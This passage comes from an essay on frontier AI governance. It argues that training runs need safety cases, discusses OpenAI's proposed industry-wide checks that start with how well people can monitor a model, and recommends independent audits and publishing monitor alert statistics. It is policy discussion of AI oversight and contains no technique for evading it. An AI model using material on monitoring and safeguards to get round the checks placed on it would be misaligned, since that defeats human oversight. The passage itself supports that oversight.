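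Supporters of a rule that makes further development depend on safety cases can reasonably reply that a run should not start if nobody can write a compelling case for it. On this view, Westover's premise is a reason to enforce the rule. Buhl and colleagues hold that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

OpenAI has proposed something similar for the whole industry. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes proposed limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as confidence in safety grew, and at each threshold a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going further. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. It argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its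 competitors, whereas under shared rules each would know what its rivals had to do.

Westover and these defenders mainly disagree about whether anyone will enforce such a rule. There is some evidence that developers can stop. After OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer, IT之家 reports, the company announced a pause in training its latest model around the time it published the guidelines. But OpenAI chose when to stop and when to resume, and a short pause is much easier than a refusal that might last for years. The industry's record on voluntary promises is mixed. Twenty companies have signed a commitment to publish safety policies, and METR found that twelve companies had published one by December 2025, though publishing a policy takes far less sacrifice than stopping a model. OpenAI's proposal also leaves open the exact threshold and how a developer would pass the check, and these details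 would determine whether a weak case gets through.

Until somebody outside the company can enforce the rule, developers can at least avoid giving false approval. The review should have three possible results: the case shows that the run is safe enough, shows that it is not, or shows neither. The third result should count as a refusal. If the leaders decide to go ahead anyway, they should sign a statement that they are doing so without an adequate safety case, and give their reasons and their own estimate of the risk. The board and the public could then no longer mistake the decision for a finding of safety, though the run itself would be no safer.

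Cotra, one of the investigators of the July attack, called in September 2026 for transparent evidence to come before auditing. An auditor who receives a finished case starts from evidence the company selected. If the company first publishes its test results, incident records and methods, many outsiders can look for problems it left out. Auditors also need a standard, and there is little agreement yet on what a good frontier safety case contains, so an audit might confirm only that the company followed its own procedure.

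Some evidence has to stay private, such as a working method for getting around the developer's safeguards, the results of some weapons tests and customers' conversations. Review by a trusted auditor with full access is better than a public summary of this evidence. The auditor can also check whether the published evidence fairly represents the rest, which people without that access cannot do. A developer can begin by publishing safe material, such as how many alerts its monitors raised, how many were real and how long staff took to respond. It could also publish the number of dissent reports and how often these changed or stopped a run.
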